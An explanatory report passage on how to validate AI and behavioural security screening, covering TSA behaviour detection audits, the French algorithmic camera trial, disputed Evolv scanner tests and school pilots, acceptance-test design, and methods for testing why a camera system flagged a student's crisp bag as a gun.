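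The arrest records could not validate the screening. Over two years at 49 airports, officers picked out about 61,000 passengers and referred about 8,700 of them to the police, who arrested 365. The database listed reasons for arrest such as warrants, suspected drugs and undeclared cash, but had no category for terrorism. TSA officials said that air marshals had passed 50 to 60 cases to other agencies to look for links to terrorism, but the agencies rarely, if ever, told the TSA what they found. Officers spent about 13,000 hours on passengers whom the police did not arrest, at 13 minutes per passenger.

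GAO recommended that the TSA limit funding for the programme until the agency had scientifically validated evidence. DHS refused, arguing that GAO had made statistical errors and misjudged the research. GAO replied that it had reproduced the study's analysis using the contractor's own methods. A defender can fairly say that the audit did not disprove the programme, since GAO itself concluded that the data on signs could not settle the question. The dispute is about who has to prove what before officers start searching people.

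By 2017 the TSA had a revised list of 36 signs, and GAO asked for the evidence behind each one. The signs included how a person swallows and how wide open their eyes are, according to the Washington Examiner's *Watchdog*. The TSA cited 178 documents, of which only three offered valid evidence. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found no valid evidence for 28 of the 36 signs. The evidence for the other eight doesn't show that officers could spot them reliably in a queue, or that the programme caught anyone dangerous. In another 2017 report, GAO found that the TSA had data on how well its baggage screening and explosives dogs worked, but none for behaviour detection. GAO repeated that the agency should continue to limit the programme's funding.

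### The French camera trial

France tested software that detects events in security video. A law of May 2023 allowed operators to use it at large sporting, recreational and cultural gatherings until March 2025, and set up a committee to evaluate the results. The Paris police, SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the city of Cannes took part. The software could not use face recognition, and a person had to decide what to do about each flag.

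The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of false alarm. A technical false alarm is a software error, such as mistaking a shadow for a person. An operational false alarm correctly reports something that doesn't matter, such as an authorised worker on the tracks. Each operator defined these categories for itself, so the figures below are only roughly comparable.

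| Operator and period | Event | Flags | Technically correct | Relevant to staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Person in a forbidden area | 1,546 | 1,222 (79%) | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | Crowd too dense | 346 | 305 (88%) | 1 |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 42 (22%) | 2 |
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned object | 270 | 102 (38%) | 21 |

Technically, 75% of the flags from RATP's software were correct, but only 14 of the 2,085 (0.7%) were relevant to RATP's security work. Both figures measure a kind of precision. The second is so low partly because thousands of police and staff were deployed for the Games and had often dealt with a problem before the flag arrived. At a station with few staff, more of the same flags might have been useful.

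SNCF reported that more than 80% of its 989 flags during the Olympics were correct, which is hard to reconcile with its other figures. It counted 660 correct flags for people in forbidden areas across all six events in its trial. Even if all 660 came from the Olympics, adding the 102 correct flags for objects and five for crowds gives 767, or 78% of the 989.

The software did best at detecting people in forbidden areas, movement in the wrong direction and dense crowds. During the Paralympics, the Paris police recorded 401 detections of dense crowds with 42 false alarms, and 21 detections of wrong-way movement with no false alarms. Abandoned objects were much harder to detect. Of SNCF's 102 correct flags for objects, 81 were for cleaning and maintenance equipment. The software also mistook station furniture, puddles and, more seriously, people sitting still for abandoned objects. The Comité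 d'évaluation notes that some of these people were homeless, so the mistakes may fall repeatedly on the same group.

The software detected fires and falls very poorly. It mistook car headlights and illuminated signs for fires, and in Cannes it mistook a pavement for a person lying on the ground. While setting up the system, the Paris police had so many false alarms for fallen people that they dropped that category before using the system live.

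During the Cannes film festival, the city's system raised 37,194 flags. Staff managed to process 25,639 of them, and none required sending anyone to the scene. Better camera positions, a higher flagging threshold and closer work with the supplier reduced the false alarms in later trials. The only flag that led to a check on the ground came at the Christmas market, where police found a blunt replica sword won at the funfair.

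### What the French trial did not measure

The trial produced little evidence about what the software missed. To count the misses, people would have had to watch the same video and note them, which the operators rarely did. The committee repeatedly asked for checks on a sample of video and wanted staff to stage abandoned bags and intrusions.

At one Paralympic site, the software flagged two police patrols that had entered a forbidden area. The committee asked whether there had been others, and the police confirmed that those were the only two that day. This was the right way to check for missed flags, but with only two patrols, the miss rate could still be as high as 78%, by the method described earlier for seeded tests. After crowding at the Gare de Lyon on 30 July 2024, SNCF checked whether the software had missed it and found that none of the cameras set up to detect dense crowds could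 have seen it.

Operators also avoided false alarms by setting high thresholds. RATP set the speed threshold for crowd movements so high that the software flagged none during the Olympics. RATP therefore had no false alarms of this kind, but also no evidence that the software could detect crowd movements.

Few flags led to an intervention. The committee counted one by the Paris police, seven by SNCF, including those in its early tests, and a few by RATP. It judged the operational benefit "limited but real", because flags also helped reviewers decide where to look, and RATP said it had halved its response time. The committee also concluded that the trial, as designed and carried out, did not violate civil liberties.

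Politicians drew different conclusions from this record. Dumortier (2026) reports in *Les libertés à l'épreuve des JO* that members of parliament and the committee agreed the cameras had not contributed significantly to the security of the Games. In February 2025 a report by the Sénat, the upper house, found the results too limited to justify either keeping or dropping the system, but noted that all four operators had praised it. A report by the Assemblée nationale called any judgement premature. These views support another trial with better measurements, but not wider use.

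### The legal position in France

Parliament extended the experiment anyway. Its first attempt failed in April 2025, when the Constitutional Council ruled that the extension was unrelated to the transport security bill that contained it, as La Quadrature du Net (2025) recounts in a submission to the Council. A later law extended the trial to the end of 2027, and the RIPOST law of 18 August 2026 extended it again to the end of 2030.

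The new law lets the authorities use the software not only at events but also at buildings and public places particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence. Authorisations for sites under permanent threat can last up to three months and be renewed, which La Quadrature du Net expects will make the cameras almost permanent in practice. The interior minister must publish a list of the sites, but lawyers were still waiting for it in early October, according to Clubic's *Drones, vidéos, reconnaissance faciale… comment la police surveille vraiment les manifestations* (2026).

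French operators can do little outside these limits. In January 2026 the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, ruled against the city of Nice because no law authorised it to analyse its camera images systematically by algorithm. A parliamentary committee removed shops from the RIPOST law, so the shop software still has no legal basis of its own. The sponsor of the shop bill told AFP that 2,000 to 3,000 shops were already using the software.

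### The minimum validation an operator could demand

An operator can collect the evidence it needs to validate a system before guards act on its flags. If the law allows the analysis, the operator can run the software on its cameras and record the flags without showing them to guards, so nobody is stopped because of a flag during the test. This answers defenders who might object that a system needs to be in use before anyone can validate it.

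The supplier should first define the event in writing, precisely enough that two strangers would classify the same video the same way, for example "a bag with nobody within two metres for 60 seconds" rather than "suspicious loitering". The definition should also cover the difficult cases from the French trial, such as cleaners' buckets and authorised workers. If the definition names a state of mind that nobody can confirm afterwards, the operator can decline the product at that point.

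Next, at least two people with no stake in the result should label a set of video clips without seeing the software's flags or each other's answers. The operator then has to check how well their labels agree, but the percentage of clips they label the same way is misleading when events are rare. Suppose two people label 1,000 clips for aggressive behaviour and each finds it in 50, but only 30 clips are marked by both.

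| | Second labeller: aggressive | Second labeller: not aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| First labeller: aggressive | 30 | 20 |
| First labeller: not aggressive | 20 | 930 |

They agree on 960 clips, or 96%. But two people who each picked 50 clips at random would agree on about 90.5% (0.05² + 0.95²). A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.96 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.58

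A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here, software that copied the first labeller exactly would detect only 60% of what the second called aggressive. The operator should tighten the definition and repeat the labelling before testing any software.

The clips must include a random sample of video that the software did not flag, because otherwise nobody can estimate how many events it missed. Suppose the software flags 200 of 100,000 one-minute clips, and labellers confirm 150 of them. The labellers also check 2,000 random unflagged clips and find three events. At that rate, all 99,800 unflagged clips would contain about 150 missed events, so the detection rate is around 50%, although precision is 75%. Because the sample contains only three events, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 25% and 83%. For rare events, the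 operator will need a much larger sample or staged events as well.

If the operator plans to stop people because of the flags, it also needs a random comparison group, without the faults of the American study. A computer should pick this group, and staff who don't know why each person was picked should give everyone the same check. The operator should decide beforehand which findings count. If such checks find something on 1% of people picked at random, the operator would need about 2,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2% among flagged people, at the usual 5% significance level. It should also compare flagged people with unflagged people of similar age, sex and ethnicity, since the apparent benefit of behaviour detection in the airport study abroad disappeared once researchers made a similar comparison.

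## Whether test results hold in a working building

People who rely on test results to judge a scanner need the error rates to hold at the entrance where it is installed. Testers choose the setting, the items and the pace at which people walk through. At a school, a thousand pupils may arrive within half an hour, carrying whatever they need that day. Results can change if staff use a different sensitivity setting, visitors carry different things, the equipment covers only part of the building, or the supplier changes the software.

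### Why the results change

The sensitivity setting matters most where staff can adjust it. The Maryland Center for School Safety's *Study on Detecting Deadly Weapons in Public Middle and High Schools* (2025), which surveyed all 24 state school districts, warns that detection depends heavily on how a system is configured. A school that lowers the sensitivity to shorten the queue can no longer rely on the detection rate from the test.

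What people carry mainly affects false alarms. Many stadium visitors bring little more than a phone and keys, while pupils bring laptops, binders and metal bottles. In Rockford, Illinois, the school district's Evolv scanners found five knives but repeatedly flagged laptops, according to district data reported by NBC 5 Chicago.

Coverage matters most for camera systems. In January 2025 a student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, shot and killed another student and then himself. Omnilert's gun-detection software was running on some of the school's cameras, but the gun was outside their view, so the software did not flag it, and more accurate software would not have either.

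Districts often leave cameras unmonitored because of the cost. Those in Maryland usually choose a subset of each school's cameras for this kind of software and pay $100 to $300 a year for each one. At those prices, a school with 150 cameras would pay between $15,000 and $45,000 a year to monitor them all. An operator can estimate the effect of partial coverage:

overall detection rate = share of incidents in view of a monitored camera × detection rate for guns in view

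If a gun is visible on camera in 40% of incidents and the software flags 90% of visible guns, the system detects a gun in 36% of incidents. A demonstration in front of a well-placed camera measures only the 90%.

Software changes are harder for an operator to notice, and a school may not know whether it has the version that the testers used. Some products also change during a trial. A weapons detector at a Pennsylvania high school, described below, collected training data from pupils throughout its pilot. If the supplier retrains the software on this data, an error rate measured in the first month may no longer be accurate by the sixth.

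### The 2021 stadium test of Evolv's scanner

The National Center for Spectator Sports Safety and Security (NCS4), part of the University of Southern Mississippi, runs what it calls operational exercises, in which security practitioners watch a product at a real event and score it against a list of criteria. In October 2021 they tested the Evolv Express scanner at a stadium in Columbus, Ohio. NCS4's public report, released in March 2022, gave it 2.84 out of 3. Evolv described NCS4 as a "fully independent third party", and its chief executive, Peter George, quoted the score to investors.

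NCS4 had also produced a longer, unpublished report, which the trade publication IPVM obtained through a freedom of information request and shared with the BBC. According to BBC News' *Manchester Arena's weapon scanning tech questioned*, the scanner detected many types of gun every time but missed large knives in 42% of 24 walkthroughs, a detection rate of 58%. IPVM gives a slightly lower rate, 53%, for all the knives in the test, and adds that the scanner was on one of its highest sensitivity settings.

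With only 24 passes, the true detection rate for large knives could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 78%, even if the passes were independent. But the result is precise enough to contradict George's claim that the company had signatures for "all the guns, all the bombs and all the large tactical knives".

A scanner that missed ten of 24 large knives could still score 2.84 because the score averaged many criteria, most of which had little to do with finding weapons. Knife detection counted no more than whether the tablet displayed a red icon when it lost its connection. The public report also merged eight weapons assessments into one score of 2.7, so a buyer reading it could not tell that the evaluators had given knife detection only 1.3. If the 2.7 was a simple average, the other seven assessments averaged about 2.9, and a perfect score for knives would have raised the combined score only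 to 2.9.

The test also had no pass mark for knives. NCS4's criteria usually require a product to detect an item at or above a stated rate, but for knives they required only that the scanner be "capable" of detecting them. Earlier drafts specified a range of blade lengths, which somebody changed to "knives" after the test.

For schools, the largest gap in the testing was that it covered small harmless belongings but not laptops, tumblers or umbrellas. A school that relied on the report would have had no measured false alarm rate for these items, which pupils carry every day. An early draft warned that such objects "will produce false alerts", but Rick Abraham, an Evolv vice-president, changed "will" to "may".

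### Payment and editing

The more than 1,000 pages of documents that IPVM obtained include a draft agreement that names Evolv as the test's sponsor at a fixed price. Two people familiar with the costs put the price at about $20,000, according to IPVM's *NCS4's Secretly Paid-For, Manipulated Research Results*. Evolv also sponsored at least two NCS4 luncheons, at a listed price of $10,000 each. The public report mentioned none of these payments.

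Evolv drafted the scoring criteria from an NCS4 template and delivered the final version the day before the test. Abraham later complained that the results "appear lower than expected". The report then went through at least 14 drafts and lost more than half its pages. An Evolv employee deleted the knife score, the finding that the scanner did not detect knives consistently, and the evaluators' recommendation for "full transparency to potential customers".

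NCS4 did not accept every request. The day before publication, Evolv's marketing chief, Dana Loof, asked whether NCS4 could delete a score of 2.3 for the scanner's audible alarm, and NCS4 kept it. But Evolv had called another score low, the one for a feature that estimates the effect of changing the sensitivity setting, and that score became "N/A". NCS4 said the evaluators had not observed the feature adequately, but IPVM points out that an earlier draft contained ratings from all three evaluators.

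Evolv did not dispute the private report's conclusions when the BBC asked about them. Loof said the company had never asked for changes to the scores, which seems to conflict with her own request about the audible alarm. She also said individual evaluators had approved any changes to their comments. Her main defence was that publishing the details would give people "a blueprint of how to get around the security screening process", and that customers could read the private report after signing a confidentiality agreement.

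That is a good reason to leave out which knives the scanner missed, but a much weaker reason to leave out the overall rate, which would help buyers far more than attackers. The BBC reported the 42% without naming the knives.

NCS4 denied that Evolv had edited the report directly and said the company had used tracked changes only to give feedback. It also said its exercises lack the controls needed for validation and that its reports are neither research nor "a validation of capabilities". If so, Evolv should not have presented the report to customers as validation, regardless of who paid for it.

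Some of IPVM's language about the case is harsh, but it bases its central claims on documents, and the FTC later similarly alleged that Evolv helped design the test and remove negative findings.

Evolv had a similar problem in Britain. It changed a press release about testing there after a discussion with the National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), the government's adviser on physical security. The company then said that an independent firm, Metrix NDT, had "tested and validated" its system using NPSA standards. According to Silicon UK's *AI Security Company Backtracks On UK Testing Claims*, Metrix NDT replied that it had carried out tests but that it was "not correct" to say it had validated the system, because judging the results was outside its remit. Buyers who are told that a scanner was independently tested still need to find out whether it passed.

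### A missed knife and a higher setting

On Halloween 2022 a student at Proctor High School in Utica, New York, stabbed another student, Ehni Ler Htoo, several times. The attacker had brought the knife into the school, which had a $3.7 million Evolv system, according to BBC News' *AI scanner used in hundreds of US schools misses knives*. The FTC alleged in its 2024 complaint that the scanners had failed to detect the seven-inch knife.

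Staff then raised the sensitivity setting. According to Gizmodo's account of the FTC's filing, this doubled the false alarm rate to 50%, so the rate must have been about 25% before. At a school with 1,000 pupils, staff would stop about 500 harmless pupils each morning instead of 250. The filing doesn't establish how many more knives the new setting would have caught.

The complaint generalised from cases like this one. According to Ferguson's summary, it alleged that Evolv Express did not reliably detect guns and knives at average settings, and that false alarms rose to as much as 50% at settings that detected weapons better.

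In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting meant to detect more knives. It warned customers that the scanners would still miss some, that false alarms would increase, and that schools might need more staff. It advised schools to add conveyor belts so that pupils' harmless items could bypass the scanner. The FTC argued that this made the system more like the cheaper metal detectors it was supposed to improve on. The 2021 stadium test took place before the new setting existed, so its results may not apply to scanners that use it.

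Evolv settled the case, so no court has decided whether these allegations are true. Some customers remain satisfied. The Granite School District in Utah leases its scanners for $280,000 over four years and spends another $250,000 a year on guards. In KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*, the district called the scanners an "effective deterrent" and reported that fewer people had brought weapons onto its campuses since they arrived. But a district that finds fewer weapons can't tell from its own records whether pupils are leaving weapons at home or the scanners are missing them. A seeded test would help to distinguish the two.

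### The New York subway pilot

In the summer of 2024, New York's police tried Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations over 30 days. After repeated requests from reporters, they released a short statement reporting 2,749 scans, 118 false alarms and 12 knives. It did not mention any guns, which implies that the scanners found none. According to City & State (2024), the Legal Aid Society called the pilot "objectively a failure".

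News outlets and critics reported very different error rates from the same counts. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* gave a false alarm rate of 4.29%. A commentary published by Roosevelt House, a public policy institute at Hunter College in New York, gave a "false positive rate of 90%". The table shows where these figures come from, assuming that each knife was found because of a flag and that no rider carried more than one.

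| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms per scan | 118 ÷ 2,749 | 4.29% |
| False alarm rate | 118 ÷ 2,737 riders without a knife | 4.31% |
| Precision | 12 ÷ 130 flags | 9.2% |
| Share of flags that were false | 118 ÷ 130 flags | 90.8% |

Both published figures are arithmetically sound, but the commentary's 90% is the share of flags that were wrong, not the false alarm rate.

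The figures also depend on what counts as a threat. City officials had promoted the scanners as a way to find guns, but the police also counted the knives as successes. If only guns count, all 130 flags were false alarms, so the false alarm rate rises to 4.7% and precision falls to zero.

None of these figures measures detection, because finding no guns could mean that no rider had one or that the system missed several. The police could have measured detection by sending officers through with test items. The statement also left out how many riders had refused a search, so the people scanned may not have been typical of those using the stations.

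The pilot was also small, averaging about 92 scans a day across the whole city. In Baltimore, 14,000 pupils at 27 high schools walk through Evolv scanners every morning, and about 30% of entries trigger a flag, school officials told a city committee in January 2026. That is around 4,200 flags a day, nearly all for laptops, cans and drink containers, according to CBS News' *False alarms, cost with AI weapons detection system in schools*. The officials said the scanners had found no weapons in the previous school year and one BB gun in the current one.

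A Baltimore school that had planned its staffing around the subway's 4% would have had to check about seven times as many bags as it expected. People's belongings may not explain the whole difference, because the two operators may have used different settings or versions. The cause hardly matters to a buyer, because the subway's figure would not have predicted the school's in either case.

### School pilots in 2026

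Two Florida high schools had similar problems within days. Pinellas County Schools began piloting walk-through weapons detectors there on 7 April 2026 and planned to continue until late May, but stopped after ten days. Students reported long queues and frequent false alarms from laptops, scissors and metal water bottles, according to FOX 13's *Pinellas County high schools halt weapon detector pilot program*. They also said staff had sometimes switched the detectors off to keep the queue moving. One parent said students had stopped bringing their school-issued computers.

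The superintendent said the district ended the pilot to avoid disrupting exams. The district's own review also found that the sensitivity needed adjusting and that the schools needed more trained staff, according to Tampa Bay 28's *Pinellas school leaders to give update on weapons detection system*. The district dropped the idea of a large-scale rollout and considered buying two units for occasional random use. A laboratory test would have revealed little about these problems because it does not involve getting people to their first lesson on time.

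The Hempfield Area School District in Pennsylvania tested a newer kind of product, Wi-AI, at its high school before relying on it. Wi-AI looks for concealed weapons by measuring how people and objects change the path of Wi-Fi signals. Its maker, CurvePoint, which grew out of research at Carnegie Mellon University, installed sensors near the school's entrances in December 2025. The launch was due in late September 2026, according to CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system*.

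By November the school had switched the system off. The system had trouble telling weapons from binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The district had hoped for 95% accuracy, which might have made Wi-AI the school's main security system, but TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) quotes superintendent Mark Holtzman as saying it was "not near 95%". CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency". He also said that Hempfield had been a test site and that the company was not currently supporting operational deployments anywhere.

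The company had sounded more confident in a press release in the spring. CurvePoint (2026) announced a contract to cover four doors at another Pennsylvania high school, claimed that Wi-AI detected "both concealed and visible threats", and said it had built the system specifically for real-world school settings.

Hempfield handled the risk sensibly. It kept its existing walk-through detector running during the trial, and it will get its money back. But the target was poor, unless the district had defined it more carefully than the public accounts suggest. "95% accuracy" could mean a 95% detection rate, a 5% false alarm rate or being right about 95% of everyone who enters. A system that never flagged anybody would easily meet the last definition.

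Maryland may produce a broader comparison. The legislature ordered a two-year study of weapons detection in middle and high schools. The first year consisted of a survey of districts, with no equipment testing. It found that 15 of the 24 districts used nothing beyond handheld metal detectors, mainly because of the cost of equipment and staff. Operators' training lasted between an hour and a day. In the second year, the Maryland Center for School Safety planned to gather formal evaluations of how well the products work and whether they are biased, with a final report due by 1 December 2026. The report's value will depend on whether those evaluations include independent field tests or mostly repeat suppliers' figures.

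The superintendent of schools in Montgomery County, Maryland, signed an agreement for a free 30-day pilot of VOLT AI's camera software in November 2025. A parents' advocate who asked for the contract in February was told that none existed, and the district released the 33-page document only in July 2026, according to FOX 5 DC's *MCPS leaders face questions over AI weapons screening contract*. The district called its first answer an honest mistake. The superintendent promised to disclose the findings once the evaluations were complete.

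### What an acceptance test should require

An operator can avoid many of these problems by making payment depend on an acceptance test, a trial of the installed system in the building where it will be used. The contract should set the terms of the test before anyone sees a result.

Both sides should start by agreeing on a list of the threats the system must detect and the harmless belongings it must usually ignore. They should sign it before the test so that nobody can reword a requirement afterwards, as happened with the knives in Columbus. The operator can build the harmless half of the list by recording what people carry on a few ordinary days. Both sides also need to decide how to classify ambiguous items. Pupils in Pinellas carried scissors as a school supply, but a security manager might reasonably want the detector to flag them. The detailed list of threats can stay in a confidential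 annex.

The parties should then fix the sensitivity setting and record it along with the software version. They must use the operator's everyday setting and measure both the detection rate and the false alarm rate at that setting. If the setting or the version changes later, the operator should be entitled to a new test. The contract should require the supplier to announce updates in advance. It should also limit who can change the setting, because a guard under pressure from a queue could otherwise change it in seconds, and the test results would no longer apply.

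The contract also needs a pass mark for each kind of error. For detection, it could require no misses in 59 independent trials for each category of threat, which is enough to claim with 95% confidence that the miss rate is under 5%. A failure in one category should fail the whole test, so that good scores for indicator lights cannot make up for missed knives.

The operator can work out an acceptable false alarm rate from the number of guards it can afford. If 1,000 pupils arrive in 30 minutes and a proper bag check takes 30 seconds, each guard can check 60 bags.

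| False alarm rate | Bags to check | Guards needed for checks |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 40 | 1 |
| 12% | 120 | 2 |
| 25% | 250 | 5 |
| 50% | 500 | 9 |

A school with two guards for bag checks should therefore reject a scanner that flags more than 12% of its pupils, however well it detects weapons. The limit should be lower still, because pupils don't arrive at an even rate. If the scanner reaches the required detection rate only at a setting that produces 25% false alarms, the school will know before buying it that it needs to hire three more guards or choose another product.

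A camera test should begin with a floor plan. The operator marks the places that matter most, such as entrances, corridors and the cafeteria, and stages test passes in all of them, including those that no monitored camera can see. Passes in the uncovered places count as misses. To be fair to the supplier, whose software can't detect a gun on a camera it doesn't monitor, the contract can include a separate rate for guns in view. The operator still needs the overall rate to know how well it has protected the building.

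An independent witness should watch the test and keep copies of the scanner's log and the video. The operator should choose and pay this person, who should have no other business with the supplier. The supplier should not be able to edit the report, but can correct factual errors through a separate written comment that the operator publishes alongside it. Some testing firms, such as Metrix NDT, won't judge the results they produce, so the contract has to state what counts as a pass.

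Finally, the operator needs the right to publish its results. Suppliers will object, as Evolv has, that results help attackers, which is a reasonable concern about detailed results. A reasonable compromise is to publish the number of passes, the detection rate for each broad category, the false alarm rate, the setting and the software version, but keep the individual items and their positions confidential. Even a category rate can help attackers if it is very low, but an operator with such a result should replace or supplement the system anyway, and can delay publication until it has.

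A test on these terms is practical. Testing three categories of threat takes 177 passes, or about three hours at one a minute, in an otherwise empty building. The operator needs plenty of volunteers to carry the items. Ordinary arrivals can supply the harmless passes at almost no extra cost if staff count everyone who enters, check every flag and record the outcome for a week or two. The supplier should receive its final payment only after both the threat passes and the harmless passes are complete.

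## Whether a stated reason shows what caused the flag

An acceptance test can show how often a system is wrong, but not why it flagged a particular person. More than a year after Omnilert's software flagged Taki Allen at Kenwood High School, nobody has publicly established what caused the flag.

According to Security Sales & Integration's *Doritos Mistaken for Gun by Baltimore, Maryland High School*, company spokesperson Blake Mitchell blamed the lighting, the colours on the crisp bag "and the way it was being held". Maryland's inspector general for education gave a different account in a report quoted by The Banner, writing that the system "did not detect a single blue potato chip bag as a threat" and was responding to the position and angle of the student's hand. The investigators described an unidentified item near his hip that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers.

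The two accounts overlap. Mitchell mentioned the grip, and Matthews reports that the inspector general also named the object's reflective properties, although that detail comes from an article Newsweek produced with an AI assistant. Allen remembered holding the bag with "two hands and one finger out", according to Hindustan Times' *AI flagged Doritos bag as gun, police handcuff four Maryland teens*. The students' lawsuit mentions both his hand movements and the bag, according to the summary in Simpson (2026), *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*. Omnilert's other statements are vaguer. It told CBS News that the image closely resembled a gun (*Baltimore County students sue over AI system that mistook Doritos bag*).

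None of these accounts reports a test that could show which explanation is right, although the district needs to know. If glare on shiny packaging caused the flag, moving a lamp or a camera might prevent the next one. But if the hand caused it, changing the lighting would not help, because any pupil holding a phone near the hip could set off the software.

The explanation a school accepts also affects whom it asks to change. Jacobs reports that after the clarinet incident in Florida, the principal asked parents to talk to their children about "the dangers of pretending to have a weapon". That assumes the student's pose caused the flag. If the software would have flagged a clarinet carried normally, following the advice would not prevent similar flags.

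### Checks that need only the scanner

With a walk-through scanner, an operator can start by comparing the box on the screen with what a search finds. But if the box marks a visitor's backpack, the guard may find something metal in it, as there is in most backpacks, and record that the box was right even if something else set off the scanner. In a fairer check, a second guard who hasn't seen the box searches everything a volunteer is carrying and notes which item most probably set off the scanner.

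The operator also has to account for matches that happen by chance. Suppose the scanner's box matches the second guard's choice for 80 of 100 volunteers. If the guard chose the backpack for 75 of them, a scanner that always marked the backpack would have matched 75 times.

Staff can test whether the marked object caused the flag by repeating the pass without it, but scanners do not always give the same result twice. Suppose the scanner marks a pupil's laptop, then doesn't flag her after staff remove it. If the scanner flags her on only 70% of passes when nothing has changed, it would not flag her on the next pass 30% of the time, even if the laptop had nothing to do with the original flag. Three passes in a row without a flag would happen by chance only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). Staff should therefore repeat the original pass several times to see how consistent the scanner is, then alternate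 passes with and without the laptop.

If the pupil also carries a binder, staff need to test the scanner with both items, each one alone, and neither. Either item may be enough to cause a flag, in which case removing only the laptop changes nothing, even though the laptop would have caused a flag by itself. Or the scanner may react only to the two together, in which case removing either one stops the flags, and a box around the laptop shows only half of the cause.

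Replacing the laptop with a plastic dummy of the same size and weight is a better test than removing it, because removing it also makes the pupil's bag lighter. Staff can then try other laptops. If a dozen other models also produce flags, the school can act on the reason "laptop". If only the pupil's does, the cause is something particular to that machine, and a general warning about laptops would inconvenience everyone else needlessly.

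### A trial for the Kenwood flag

A camera flag takes more work to reproduce because the object is only part of the scene. The district could still run a trial at the same spot with the same camera, changing three things: what the volunteer holds (a crisp bag or nothing), the position of the hands (as in the flagged image or relaxed), and the light (as it was that evening or evened out with portable lamps). If 20 volunteers each perform all eight combinations in random order, the district gets 160 passes, 20 for each combination.

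The police and the school's safety staff would need to know about the trial, and the flags should go only to the people running it. The table shows invented results for three possible causes, given as the number of flags in 20 passes.

| Object | Hands | Light | If glare on the bag is the cause | If hand position is the cause | If all three are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag | As in image | Evening | 16 | 16 | 16 |
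| Bag | As in image | Even | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| Bag | Relaxed | Evening | 16 | 1 | 1 |
| Bag | Relaxed | Even | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| None | As in image | Evening | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| None | As in image | Even | 1 | 16 | 1 |
| None | Relaxed | Evening | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| None | Relaxed | Even | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Re-enacting the incident exactly cannot settle the argument, because the top row is the same whichever cause is right, so the evidence has to come from the other rows. Flags for empty hands in the right position would support the inspector general. Flags for a relaxed hand holding a bag in the evening light would support the supplier's emphasis on lighting. If flags appear only in the top row, each account has identified part of the cause, which would fit Mitchell's fuller statement.

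The district should look at the separate rows rather than the averages. In the glare column, evening light raises the share of passes with a flag from 5% to 42.5% on average, but the increase is 75 percentage points when there is a bag and zero when there isn't.

Twenty repeats are enough to reveal effects this large. A result of 16 in 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 56% to 94%, and a result of 1 in 20 with a true rate of up to about 25%. The inspector general described only an "unidentified item", so the district could also test a third object, such as a dark phone. If the phone produced as many flags as the bag, the bag's colour and shine would not matter.

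The trial's main weakness is that real false alarms may be much harder to reproduce than these. This scene came to attention because the software flagged it, and the software might ignore nearly identical scenes most of the time. If it flags only 5% of exact re-enactments, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 passes in the top row will raise a flag. Recording scores as well as flags would solve this. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police* reports that, according to the lawsuit, the alert carried a 90% confidence rating, so the software evidently calculates one. A score that rises from 20% to 60% when a volunteer changes hand position is useful evidence even if neither score is high enough for a flag. But the district would probably need Omnilert to export the scores for passes that raised no flag.

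The same trial could test whether the software works properly on dark-skinned people, which Allen's grandfather doubts. Even software that does not use race could give different results, because skin tone affects the contrast between a hand and the object it holds, particularly in poor light. The district could recruit volunteers with a range of skin tones and compare their scores in the same positions. Twenty people would be too few to find a small difference.

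The trial would also have to use the software version that was running in October 2025. Results from a newer version would explain flags the district may get in future, but not the one that brought the police to Kenwood.

### Tests on stored images

An auditor who can rerun images through the software can test the original picture instead of an imitation. Omnilert says its alerts include still images and a short video clip, so the Kenwood files may still exist.

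In a deletion test, the auditor covers or alters one part of the image, runs the image through the software again and records how far the score falls. The auditor repeats this on patches of equal size elsewhere in the image, because any alteration may change the score a little. Suppose the original score is 90%. If painting the crisp bag a dull grey lowers the score to 40%, while altering other patches leaves it between 86% and 91%, the bag's appearance clearly affected the score. If the score instead stays at 88% with the bag repainted but falls to 30% when the auditor redraws the extended finger, the inspector general's account becomes more plausible.

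The inspector general's report referred to the student's hand "movement", but The Banner describes software that searches individual image frames. An auditor with the video clip could also test whether movement mattered by running the frames through the software in the wrong order. If the scores don't change, the software was reacting to the hand's position at one moment, not its movement.

Tests with altered images can mislead because a grey rectangle in the middle of a photograph is unlike anything in the training images. The software may react to the rectangle rather than to the loss of what it covered. Hooker and colleagues (2019), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, dealt with this by deleting the supposedly important pixels from all the images and retraining the model. If those pixels had mattered, the retrained model should have been much less accurate.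 For several popular ways of finding important pixels, accuracy fell no more than when the researchers deleted pixels at random.

Few operators could afford retraining. A cheaper precaution is to fill the gap in several ways, such as with blurred background, a plain colour and a realistic substitute object, and to trust the result only if it is the same each time. With baggage X-rays, staff can avoid editing the image by repacking the bag without the item and scanning it again.

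### What heat maps show

Most heat maps are calculated from the model's internal values and may reveal little about the model, even though they look like the results of a deletion test.

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether heat maps depend on what an image-recognition model has learned. They replaced a trained model's learned values with random ones, layer by layer, until it could no longer recognise anything. A heat map that explained the trained model should have changed completely. With some methods it did, but with others, including guided backpropagation, it hardly changed. Those methods mostly trace the edges of objects, as a simple edge-detection filter would. An outline of a gun looks like a convincing reason for a gun flag, but the randomised model would have produced nearly the same picture.

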